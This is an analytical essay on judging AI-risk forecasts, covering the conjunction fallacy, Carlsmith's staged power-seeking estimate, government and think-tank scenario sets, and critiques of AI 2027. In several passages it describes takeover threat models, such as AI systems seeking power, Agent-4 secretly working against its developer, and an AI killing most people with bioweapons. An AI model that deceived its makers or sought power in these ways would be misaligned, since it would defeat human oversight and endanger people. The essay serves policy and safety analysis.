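Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explained such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has some amount of "support", the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Unpacking a broad category, or listing the separate cases inside it, usually increases support for that category. Suppose an adviser's support is 2 for "a serious AI incident next year" and 8 for "no serious incident". They will judge the probability of an incident to be 2 / 10 = 0.2. If someone lists several kinds of incident and support for an incident rises to 4, the estimate becomes 4 / 12, or about 0.33. If someone instead lists the reasons why no incident might occur and support for that alternative rises to 12,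 the estimate falls to 2 / 14, or about 0.14. In either case, the adviser has learned nothing new about AI unless the list includes something they had forgotten.

Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by giving 59 doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain. One group estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 per cent on average. The other group's list named three more diagnoses. This group gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent, although together they covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". Its average estimate for gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 16 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the first group.

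In another test, Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 doctors in Tel Aviv the case of a man who had had a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living for more than ten years. The four average estimates added up to 164 per cent, although only one of the outcomes could happen. When medical students were given the same case with only two outcomes, survival and death in hospital, the averages added up to 99 per cent. The probabilities given to a set of scenarios could also add up to more than 100 per cent if each reader judged only one scenario.

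Unpacking a general category into specific possibilities can change decisions as well as estimates. Medical students read about a woman with a fever and a headache. Some then read that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis", while others saw a list of five diagnoses that also included sinusitis. In the first group, 20 per cent recommended a brain scan, compared with 32 per cent in the second. Similarly, an official who reads a long list of AI dangers may ask for more safety tests than one who reads a short list. The first official could be overreacting, or the second could be complacent.

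The theory predicts that people's estimates for a statement and its opposite will add up to 100 per cent, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues later found totals both above and below that in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues reported that unpacking a category into unusual examples could make the whole category seem less probable, not more. A few far-fetched stories about loss of control may therefore leave readers less worried than a one-line description would.

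The two main biases have opposite effects, but both arise because people judge probability by what a description brings to mind. A vivid story supplies causes and examples for one route to an AI catastrophe, so that route seems more likely than it is. The same reader may think of few other routes and so underestimate the overall probability of a catastrophe.

### Morgan and Keith on energy storylines

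M. Granger Morgan and David Keith used this research to criticise scenarios of energy use and carbon emissions. In *Improving the Way We Think About Projecting Future Energy Use and Emissions of Carbon Dioxide* (2008), they argued that detailed storylines make people overconfident about the future. Analysts had often used such storylines to represent uncertainty, usually without giving them probabilities. Morgan and Keith thought this practice was more likely to make people underestimate the range of possible futures than to broaden their thinking.

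As writers add detail to a storyline, most people find it more probable. They also find it harder to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome, even when those ways are just as likely. For instance, a reader might come to associate high emissions with one story about population and trade, and forget that cheap coal could produce them even if that story were wrong.

Morgan and Keith argue that detailed storylines narrow the range of futures people consider possible. They base this on general research into judgement and on the record of long-range energy projections, which had been systematically overconfident. That record shows that energy analysts needed help, but many of the overconfident projections did not come from storylines. Morgan and Keith did not run a direct test, which would give some analysts detailed storylines and others simple ranges, then compare how wide a range of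 futures each group considered possible. Their claim is a reasonable inference from the judgement experiments, and it is strongest for a reader who sees only one story.

### Does splitting a claim into stages make it look too unlikely?

A person could try to avoid the conjunction fallacy by estimating the probability of each step in a story and multiplying the estimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has warned about both the fallacy and a way this method can go wrong. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asked readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. He later described a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits a claim into many stages, gives each a moderate probability and arrives at an overall probability that is far too low.

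Yudkowsky identified three reasons why people underestimate an outcome's probability when they divide the path to it into stages. They do not fully consider what the earlier stages having happened would imply about the later ones. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 1. They also forget that the outcome could occur without passing through the listed stages. His best-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Silver gave each stage a chance of about 50 per cent, which put Trump's overall chance at roughly 2 per cent, and Trump won the nomination. But events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen, so this one result does not prove that the method was wrong.

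The most prominent staged estimate in AI risk is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 caused by advanced AI systems that make plans and act on them with some awareness of their situation. The probability he gives each stage assumes that the earlier stages have happened.

| Stage | Probability |
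|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
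| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. Small changes in the probabilities can change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would bring it to about 12 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would bring it to about 2 per cent. Modest changes of mind at several stages could therefore explain the revision, so it does not show that Carlsmith had committed the fallacy.

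Yudkowsky's first charge is hard to prove here. Carlsmith used conditional probabilities, as the arithmetic requires, but the later ones are difficult to judge. At the fifth stage, he had to imagine a world in which AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. Such damage would suggest that defences were weak, which makes a complete loss of control more likely, but it would also give governments a strong reason to prevent one. Someone could honestly weigh both and arrive at his 40 per cent.

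The second charge is stronger. A person who knows nothing about any of the stages and gives each one 50 per cent will get 25 per cent with two stages and 1.6 per cent with six, and the number of stages should not matter that much. Carlsmith did give his last stage 95 per cent, so he was willing to use a high number where he thought it was right. One way to test his other numbers is to combine several stages and compare the result with a direct estimate. His last four stages together imply a chance of catastrophe of about 10 per cent if such systems are feasible and the incentives are strong. A reader who would have estimated 30 per cent directly has found an inconsistency, but still has to work out whether the direct estimate or one of the stages is wrong.

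The third charge is correct but limited. Carlsmith's figure covers only one type of catastrophe, up to 2070. It excludes catastrophes that people deliberately use AI to cause, for example, so anyone who treats 5 per cent as the total risk from AI has misread it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that Carlsmith's format pushed the estimate of risk down. He thought that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. But dividing survival into required steps biases the estimate of risk upward. If survival requires five things to go right and each has a probability of 0.7, the chance of survival is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. In *AI Survival Stories*, by contrast, the estimate of doom falls with every source of safety a writer adds.

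Defenders of staged estimates reply that some outcomes require several things to happen. A large AI disaster, for example, would not guarantee the permanent defeat of humanity. Critics who think there are many more routes to catastrophe can write down their own model for others to check. The format also doesn't force a low estimate. Reviewers who worked through Carlsmith's stages reached totals from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent, with Soares at the high end. They all used the same stages, so the range mostly reflects their disagreement about AI.

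The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a reason to check an estimate made by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages, not to reject it. Yudkowsky supported the idea with examples and argument, while experiments have shown that people overestimate the probability that several things will all happen. Someone who stops multiplying and asks how likely the whole story feels will be exposed to this error, which Tversky and Kahneman found.

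### Checks for a reader

A reader can start by restating the scenario without its details. The detailed version of the cyberattack becomes "criminals use AI to put a hospital supplier out of action for several weeks". This short version must be at least as probable as the full story. If it seems less probable, the reader has either been persuaded by the details or learned about a route they had not considered. In the second case, they should raise their estimate for the short version.

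Estimating the probability of the broader class before reading the story is better still. For a health ministry, the class might be all cyberattacks that force hospitals to postpone operations, whoever carries them out. A similar step helped in Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack survey. When people first estimated what percentage of the men were over 55, the share who made the conjunction error fell from 65 to 31 per cent. When they also gave counts out of 100 men instead of percentages, it fell to 11 per cent. A reader can use counts too, by imagining 100 possible versions of the next five years and asking in how many of them hospitals postpone operations, and in how many of those an AI-assisted attack is the cause.

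The other outcomes deserve the same amount of detail. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail and to unpack the alternatives to a diagnosis they favour. The ministry's advisers could list the ways an attack might fail, such as a mail filter that works or backups that survive. They should also consider "other causes", since the mechanics' results suggest that even experts will underestimate how likely those are.

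Finally, the reader can remove one detail at a time and ask whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose the ministry is deciding whether to pay for a second software supplier, and its hospitals can manage for ten days without the first. The ministry needs to know only how likely the software is to be unavailable for more than ten days, whatever the cause. But Tversky and Kahneman point out that a more precise statement can be more useful even though it is less likely to be true. For example, a forecast that inflation will be between 6 and 9 per cent may be more useful than a safer forecast of 3 to 12.

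## Building a small set of contrasting futures

Planners often write several deliberately different scenarios to keep readers from fixing on a single story. Many use morphological analysis to choose a handful of futures from the enormous number they could describe.

### How morphological analysis works

The planner first lists the factors that are both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI becomes and who can use it. The planner then gives each a few possible values and forms every combination. Ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations, which would take more than 18 years of nonstop work to review at one minute each.

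Planners therefore compare values two at a time. Ten factors with five values each form 45 pairs of factors, each with 25 pairs of values, so there are 1,125 judgements to make. If the planner decides that "AI outperforms experts at everything" cannot go with "AI changes hardly any jobs", that one decision removes 390,625 complete combinations. This saves a great deal of work, but if the decision is hasty, the planner discards all those futures without anyone having looked at them.

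Even a thorough consistency check will rarely reduce a large set of combinations to five. If the planner struck out a tenth of the pairs at random, about 80,000 combinations would remain. The last and most important cuts therefore depend on judgement.

In a Convergence Analysis survey of methods, Katzke suggests that four to six factors is about the limit for reasoning through every combination unaided. Some of the scenario sets in the survey vary only one factor. The economist Anton Korinek used three timelines: business as usual, AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. The AI company Anthropic used three levels of difficulty in making AI safe.

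### The UK government's five worlds

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) began with 27 uncertainties, which the office grouped into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each, it described two extreme outcomes for 2030, which gave 32 combinations. The office checked every outcome against every other, which left 13 combinations. Experts then voted, and the office kept the five that seemed most diverse and interesting.

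The office needed two-valued axes to narrow the set of scenarios, but called them "an unrealistically binary simplification". It restored the complexity afterwards by scoring the published scenarios from 1 to 5. AI "Wild West", for example, scores 3 for capability, although the selection had considered only the extremes.

In June 2026, the Government Office for Science published a revised set of five scenarios with six uncertainties. It separated job displacement from adoption because how widely people use AI is a different question from how it affects their jobs. Four of the scenarios are based on earlier ones. The office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities.

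| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores summarise the scenario narratives and are not measurements. An annex has a small error, giving Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.

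### How CFG removed combinations

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind *The future of AI*, worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. Its team first chose 25 factors for their decision relevance, meaning that a change in any one could redirect billions in AI investment, reshape international agreements or alter research priorities. They then cut the list to nine by asking whether each factor was causally independent of the others. They dropped public backlash because it mattered mainly through its effects on other factors, and job loss because it followed largely from how autonomous AI became.

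The UK office, by contrast, gave jobs their own axis. This choice is clearly better for an employment ministry, because a test of causal independence can exclude the outcome that the user has to manage.

Each of CFG's nine factors either happens or does not, so there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The team gave four examples of combinations they removed:

- The United States and China are in an AI arms race, but AI cannot yet speed up AI research threefold.
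- One developer leads all others by at least a year, the US lead over China is less than a year, and there is no international agreement.
- Nobody knows how to keep very capable AI systems aligned with their developers' goals, but AI cannot speed up research either.
- Powerful AI models are free to download, but no large-scale misuse follows.

The team thought an arms race was unrealistic without AI that accelerates research, because governments would not otherwise treat AI as a security priority. But governments might start racing before anyone has built such AI, because they expect it. The rule about the one-year lead follows from the definitions if the leader is American, but all three conditions could hold if a Chinese developer were a year ahead. The rule therefore also excludes a future that an American or European official might well want to consider.

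CFG excluded the possibility that open models are harmless because misuse mattered more for policy and the team wanted a manageable number of scenarios, "not because it is unlikely." The code printed beside this rule describes the opposite case, in which open models' guardrails fail. Readers can catch such mismatches only because CFG published its rules, which is a good reason for others to publish theirs.

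Together, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team grouped these into about ten narratives, merging variations that did not change a scenario's implications for decisions. This is sensible, but they had no particular decision in mind. A negotiator drafting a treaty would merge different cases than a ministry choosing a hospital supplier would.

About 20 experts then commented on the drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but the comments led them to add an ending in which the rivals settle into a long standoff. The finished set has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off, each with two endings. The Centre for Future Generations introduces them using only two variables: how fast AI progresses and how many actors control its development. It warns that neither is precisely defined, so readers should not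 treat this simple summary as the full analysis.

### The OECD's four trajectories

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), presents four scenarios organised around one question, whether AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It discusses possible variations after each scenario, so readers can take in the main contrast before deciding whether they need the variations.

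The Northlines gives a range of AI capability from a plateau at roughly today's level to systems that broadly surpass human abilities. In the UK set, however, even the lowest capability score describes AI substantially better than that of 2026, so a department whose plan depends on AI getting better cannot use that set to find out what would happen if improvement stopped.

The three sets have a similar number of scenarios, but they are not independent evidence that this is the right number. Hobbs wrote the OECD set and advised on the UK and CFG sets, and CFG took the UK's use of morphological analysis as support for its choice of method.

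### How fine, and how many?

The first UK set started from 32 combinations, with two values on each axis. Five values on each axis would have produced 3,125. Both the UK office and CFG therefore used coarse values to choose their scenarios and added finer detail when writing them. For example, CFG gave each scenario a starting growth rate for the computing power in the largest training run, from 2.5 times a year in Plateau to 3.5 times in Take-off. A consistency check on coarse values cannot cover details added later, so reviewers also have to look for contradictions in the finished stories.

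Two values are enough if the best option changes at the boundary between them. CFG drew one of its boundaries at a one-year lead. That boundary puts leads of two months and eleven months in the same category, which is a problem for an official who would act differently only if the lead fell below three months. A third value would help, but moving the boundary would be simpler.

CFG expected about ten scenarios to offer enough variety without overwhelming readers, though it based this on judgement rather than on testing with readers. To make the ten endings easier to follow, it had related stories share an opening until an event separated them. The UK's health department received five scenarios and used three.

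### Whether to attach probabilities

Like the UK office, CFG gives no probabilities. It considered adding them, but wanted readers to discuss each future and the decisions that could lead to it. Parson argued for including probabilities in climate scenarios, and his argument has merit here too. If a policy works in four scenarios but fails badly in Take-Off, whether it needs changing depends on how likely something like Take-Off is, or at least on how much the change would cost.

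The five scenarios also overlap, which makes it hard to give them probabilities that add up to 100 per cent. The Government Office for Science says that the real future will contain elements of all five and could move from one to another. Estimating the probability of a scenario's exact scores would not help either, since six axes with five values each allow 15,625 combinations and almost any one of them is very unlikely.

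A planner can instead assign probabilities to something broader, such as the OECD's four trajectories, which are closer to mutually exclusive. A single axis can also be enough. A ministry worried about cyberattacks could estimate the probability that AI security in 2030 is poor, whatever happens to jobs.

### Leaving out the government's own actions

The Government Office for Science left UK policy out of both sets of scenarios, which made every scenario in the first set difficult. Most of the experts it consulted thought that good outcomes would require government action, so it deliberately included no largely favourable future. It conceded that a UK government that did nothing before 2030 was implausible, but it meant the scenarios to be a baseline for comparison rather than forecasts.

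The separation is hard to maintain. In Augmented Growth, allies "including the EU and Five Eyes nations" have agreed on international safety standards. The UK belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so its government has presumably already acted. An official could not use this scenario to test a British campaign for such standards, because the allies have already agreed on them.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated risks in one future where governments and organisations carry on as they are and in another where they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The gap between the two ratings is an estimate of what those efforts would achieve, the sort of information Sarma and colleagues wanted from forecasts. But "pragmatic efforts" covers many policies at once, so readers can't tell from the gap which of them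 is worth adopting.

### Do such worlds tell anyone what to do?

The Government Office for Science gives its five worlds no probabilities or options, in effect leaving departments to make them useful for decisions. It kept the worlds broad so that departments would share a baseline and not plan for incompatible futures. It asks each team to consider, "if the world looked like this, what would it mean for my area?" It also suggests choosing a preferred future and working backwards to the steps that would lead there.

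These scenarios give the health ministry in the earlier example some of what it needs to decide whether to pay for a second software supplier. The case for a second supplier is stronger in Open Frontier, where attackers gain the advantage, and in Take-Off, where an AI system with hidden aims controls critical systems. It is weaker in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, where defences mostly keep up. Transformation Economy is less clear, because security is good but so much depends on AI that a successful attack would do more damage. The ministry has learned that security and dependence on AI matter to its decision and that world trade in AI probably does not. It still has to work out how long an attack might last and what a second supplier would cost.

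That is useful but modest, and the office did not promise much more, saying that its first set of scenarios might not suit every AI policy question as published. Anthropic's three levels of difficulty show that a set can be far simpler and still guide action. If making AI safe proves easy, better techniques help developers build beneficial systems, and if it proves impossible, the failure of those techniques gives Anthropic evidence to convince others. Anthropic could be this direct because it was writing for itself.

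The UK's Department of Health and Social Care has tried adding the missing detail. It changed the cooperation axis to whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it, and the adoption axis to whether the health system becomes locked in to a supplier's platform. Staff then refined the scenarios using interviews with clinicians, regulators and others. The department reports that this made the scenarios relevant to its decisions, but it names no decision that changed.

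The department's choice to take advanced AI for granted looks risky. It kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. This excluded Slow Burn, in which public opposition deters the use of AI in healthcare, and Open Frontier, in which frequent cyberattacks disrupt critical infrastructure. A health strategy that relies on savings from AI would face one of its hardest tests in Slow Burn.

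### Faults that a reader can find

Readers can find several faults in a set of scenarios by looking down the columns of its score table. In the first UK set, the scores for global cooperation were 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3. Countries didn't cooperate well in any of the five worlds, so any policy that needed close international cooperation would have struggled in all of them. The 2026 set corrects this with the Augmented Growth scenario.

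Comparing two columns shows whether the axes move together. The Government Office for Science defines its axes as factors that should be independent, but its annex lists many links between them. In the 2026 set, every scenario that scores 3 or more for capability scores at least 4 for adoption. The office acknowledges that law, high prices or public distrust might limit the use of very capable AI. The first set included such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for adoption. When the office merged it into Take-Off, the set lost that combination, as well as the combination of very high capability and open access. If capability determined everything else, the six axes would amount to a single scale, and the five scenarios would differ only in severity.

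Some axes really are linked, and scenarios that ignored those links would make no sense. But it is a mistake to treat a tendency as a rule and drop the exceptions, because those may be the cases in which a policy fails.

It is harder to see when planners have removed scenarios because they found them dull or inconvenient. It helps if they publish the rejected combinations and label each one as impossible, unlikely or merely uninteresting. CFG's decision about open models belongs in the last group, and it could affect advice. Open models spread without disaster in one of CFG's endings, A Bright Winter, but these are mostly older or smaller models. The set has no future in which powerful open models do more good than harm, so it makes a ban on them look better than it should. The same decision pushes the set towards a single threat, misuse. A reader can check for this by writing the main harm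 next to each scenario and counting how often each one recurs.

A set of scenarios can also be too easy for policies to pass. The Government Office for Science drew some "low regret" policies from its first set, including better AI skills, less biased models and stronger international collaboration. These help in all five scenarios, but people could have thought of them without the scenarios. A policy may pass everywhere because it is robust, or because it is vague and nobody has counted the cost. The organisers can tell the difference by fixing a budget, making two policies compete for it, and writing down in advance what would count as failure. If no version of either policy fails in any scenario, the scenarios are not testing them.

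### Letting experts' ratings choose the set

In the study with more than 15 million combinations, Kilian and colleagues relied more on a computer to select scenarios. According to Katzke, writing for Convergence Analysis, they asked experts what to expect for each factor, such as the strength of international governance, and used a computerised form of morphological analysis to find the four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. The scenarios are called "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence".

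This method uses the links between factors, and it prevents anyone from dropping a scenario late because it makes awkward reading. However, the researchers still choose the factors and the experts, and the clusters show what the experts believe, which may be wrong. Katzke points out that AI experts disagree widely and that the wording of a question can change their answers.

Clustering looks for the densest groups of answers, so it also tends to favour futures that many experts have in mind and can easily miss a combination that only two thought likely. That combination may matter more to a planner who wants to know where a policy would fail.

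## Writing a single detailed narrative

A narrative scenario follows a single chain of events, with named actors and dates, for as long as the writer thinks is worthwhile, whereas each scenario in a set has to be fairly short. The best-known example about AI is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit. It starts with the unreliable AI assistants of mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every mental task, by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the AI wipes out humanity.

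### How the team wrote it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, used to work at OpenAI. In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he wrote a less ambitious forerunner, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which covered the years 2022 to 2026. His team says that he got many things wrong but foresaw models that reason step by step in writing, sweeping controls on exports of AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. The list is impressive, but nobody can calculate a success rate from the correct predictions alone.

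Kokotajlo and three co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that draft and started again. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments and companies. They say they were not trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote the disaster ending first and later added a more hopeful branch from the same point.

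The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview that the events remained the team's best guess at what would happen, and that this separates a scenario forecast from fiction.

The team said they included so much detail partly because claims about the future are often too vague to check, whereas concrete ones let people see years later who was right. Working through the whole story also made them notice questions and connections they had missed. They said their goal was to predict accurately, not to make a recommendation, and they were not writing for a particular decision maker.

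### What the story specifies

The story centers on two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, each of which helps build the next. The story expresses this help as a multiplier, where 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms three times as fast as it would without AI.

| Period | Main events | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
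| Mid to late 2025 | AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain builds the largest data centres yet. | Not given |
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's research. | 1.5 |
| Mid to late 2026 | China starts to nationalise its AI research. Junior programmers struggle to find work. | About 2 |
| January–February 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2 and keeps it private. China steals it. | 3 |
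| March 2027 | Agent-3 codes better than any human. | 4 |
| April–June 2027 | Safety staff cannot tell whether Agent-3 is honest. Most human researchers become useless. | 10 |
| July–August 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheaper version. The White House makes plans for attacks on Chinese data centres. | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses all human AI researchers and secretly works against OpenBrain. | 50 |
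| October 2027 | A leak causes public outrage. A committee of officials and executives must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. | Not given |

Many of the details are much finer than this. For example, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, and 25 per cent of Americans approve of OpenBrain in July 2027.

The story's dates get more precise as the evidence for them gets weaker. The story covers 2025 and 2026 in periods of several months, and the team based those years largely on existing trends in computing power and test scores. It covers 2027 month by month, although the team warns that its uncertainty rises sharply after 2026 and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

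The project's *About Us* page describes April 2027 as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team's tabletop exercise starts there, and its outcomes vary widely. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the games, and a few games have ended in world war. The events that would matter most to a government, including the committee's choice, all come after April 2027.

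### The case for concreteness

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested several reasons why people rarely write concrete stories about AI catastrophe. Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, so writers settle for something vaguer. A reader with the right background will spot a mistake, which is demoralising, and others may use the mistake to dismiss the writer's whole view. The stories are also slow and hard to write, and it isn't obvious what anyone would do with them. He still thought they could be a public good, useful to sceptics and to people with many different views. A concrete story combines a set of guesses and shows how they could lead to a good or bad outcome.

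In October 2025, Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project proposed a more definite use for scenarios, which was to test policies. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policies for advanced AI fail this test when someone tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next, and whether each actor is doing what its interests suggest. "Win the race against China", for instance, leaves open what the winner should do during the year or so before China catches up.

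One of the team's examples concerns a law that makes AI developers pay for the harm they cause. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026 and events otherwise follow *AI 2027*. OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally without knowing whether it can trust the system, and DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but it gives up its lead if it shuts the system down. The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it does little to resolve this dilemma, because there may be no court left to award damages if Agent-4 takes over.

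Supporters of liability could reply that they are worried about a different future, in which criminals misuse AI and the courts survive, or that liability was only meant to be one part of a larger package. The team accepts both replies. It suggests that supporters then describe a future in which the law changes the outcome, and ask how likely that future is and how much they had to contrive the story to reach it.

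Another possible reply is that a law passed in 2026 could have made OpenBrain more careful while building Agent-3, so that it never faced this choice. Anyone who adds the law to the story must also rewrite the months in between.

The example needs surprisingly little detail. It depends on a system used inside the company, doubts about its loyalty and a close rival, but not on the number of protesters or the month of the theft. The team says more detail is better, but that even a one-page scenario is better than nothing. Its own example suggests that one page can be enough to find a serious gap.

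Scenario scrutiny also changed the team's own plans. While writing their next scenario, they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had an AI that could outperform the best human coders. They realised that each country would need to check that the other was complying, and that much of the technology for this did not exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it. This experience is better evidence for the method than an invented example, although it comes from the people promoting the method.

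One reader objected that governments often act on a leader's pride or whim rather than in their country's interests. The team had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where they allow for actors who fail to serve their own interests but want the writer to say why.

### One story without odds

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus complained that the team had described one future in detail without seriously analysing the alternatives or estimating their probabilities. To show how unlikely the disaster was, he supposed that it required eight unlikely things, gave each a 5 per cent chance and treated them as independent. That gives a probability of 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

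The team can fairly reply that it wrote a second ending, offered 2,500 dollars for good alternative scenarios, and published probability ranges for when AI would outperform the best human coders. Marcus's own figure depends heavily on the 5 per cent, which he didn't derive from evidence, and on treating the eight events as independent. They probably aren't, since an AI that speeds up research makes the later breakthroughs more likely. He also treats delay as much the same as failure. If reliable AI researchers arrive three years later than in the story, its warning may still be right.

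But Marcus is right that important probabilities are missing. The published ranges cover the speed of AI progress, while the scenario gives no odds for the theft, Agent-4 turning against its makers, or the committee's decision. The team later conceded that a story doesn't show which of its parts are likely, because it would be awkward to write that something happens "with 38% probability". The team recommended footnotes and supplements instead.

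Readers evidently missed some of these. In November 2025, the team added a note to the top of *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates were somewhat later, which is easy to overlook when the title contains a year.

### Precise numbers from weak models

Marcus also argued that graphs and citations made a thriller look like science. The forecast relies heavily on work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. The forecasting team expected the doubling to keep getting faster. Marcus considered METR's graph flawed, and pointed out that the supporting forecasts showed only that superhuman coding *could* arrive by 2027, and only one forecaster gave that at least a 50 per cent chance.

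The team's later corrections support part of this criticism. In July 2025, it pushed back its median date for superhuman coding by a year and a half, twice the nine months the story allows between superhuman coding and superintelligence. In December, it replaced an incorrectly generated curve on one of its graphs.

The team's best reply is that precise claims make such errors easier to find. It offered 100 dollars to anyone who found one and left dated corrections on the page. This makes the work more trustworthy, but it doesn't justify naming a month for an event that could easily be years away. The dates help readers follow the story and graders score it, but a policy maker would learn more from the range of possible dates.

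### What the defenders would do

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised the AI 2027 scenario for giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the disaster ending, the AI releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in mid-2030, and most people die within hours. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029.

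Buterin thinks a world capable of this could also defend itself against a pandemic. He suggests that better air filtering could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he says would stop even measles. He makes similar arguments about computer security and about AI assistants that protect people from manipulation.

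A defender of *AI 2027* could reply that these measures only help if the hostile AI doesn't already control them. Buterin accepts this, and his argument requires that local authorities run their own security, that the AI cannot hack all of them at once, and that it cannot persuade people that defence is unnecessary. All three conditions might fail in a world that has given one AI control of its laboratories and networks. Buterin also admits that his case is weaker if superintelligence arrives soon.

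The disagreement matters for policy. If defence is hopeless, the outcome depends on whether the first superintelligence is friendly, which may seem a reason to help a careful company win the race. If defence can work, letting anyone get far ahead is dangerous, and spreading the technology more widely looks safer. *AI 2027* assumes one answer without arguing for it. But Buterin could find this assumption only because the story included a specific weapon and date. A general statement that "AI might defeat humanity" would have given him much less to check.

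### Whether vividness steers policy

Finally, Marcus argues that the story may encourage the race it warns about. He says that talk of imminent superintelligence helps AI companies raise money, and that a plot about Chinese spies feeds the fears of hawks in both the United States and China. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading it both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convert the reader. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the American vice president, JD Vance, read *AI 2027*.

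The team replies that it endorsed neither ending as a road map and promised to publish recommendations later. Marcus also says that the story never considers working with China, which isn't quite right. In August 2027, American diplomats discuss an arms control treaty, but China's approaches lead nowhere. Including the treaty may influence readers more than leaving it out would have, because they see cooperation fail without learning how likely that was.

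Marcus says that *AI 2027* "probably" speeds up the race, but he offers no evidence that it has. A vice president read it, but that doesn't show that it changed any policy. The risk is still real, because detail can make a story seem much more likely to a reader. The team also acknowledges this risk, calling anchoring on one scenario "perhaps the biggest risk" of writing one.

### How 2025 turned out

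The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the first year of the story with what happened. For each numerical prediction, it estimates how fast the real world moved relative to the story. Overall, the real pace was about 65 per cent of the predicted one.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
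| Leading company's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date when a leading AI company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The team judged most of the predictions without numbers, such as the rise of clumsy AI agents, to be on pace.

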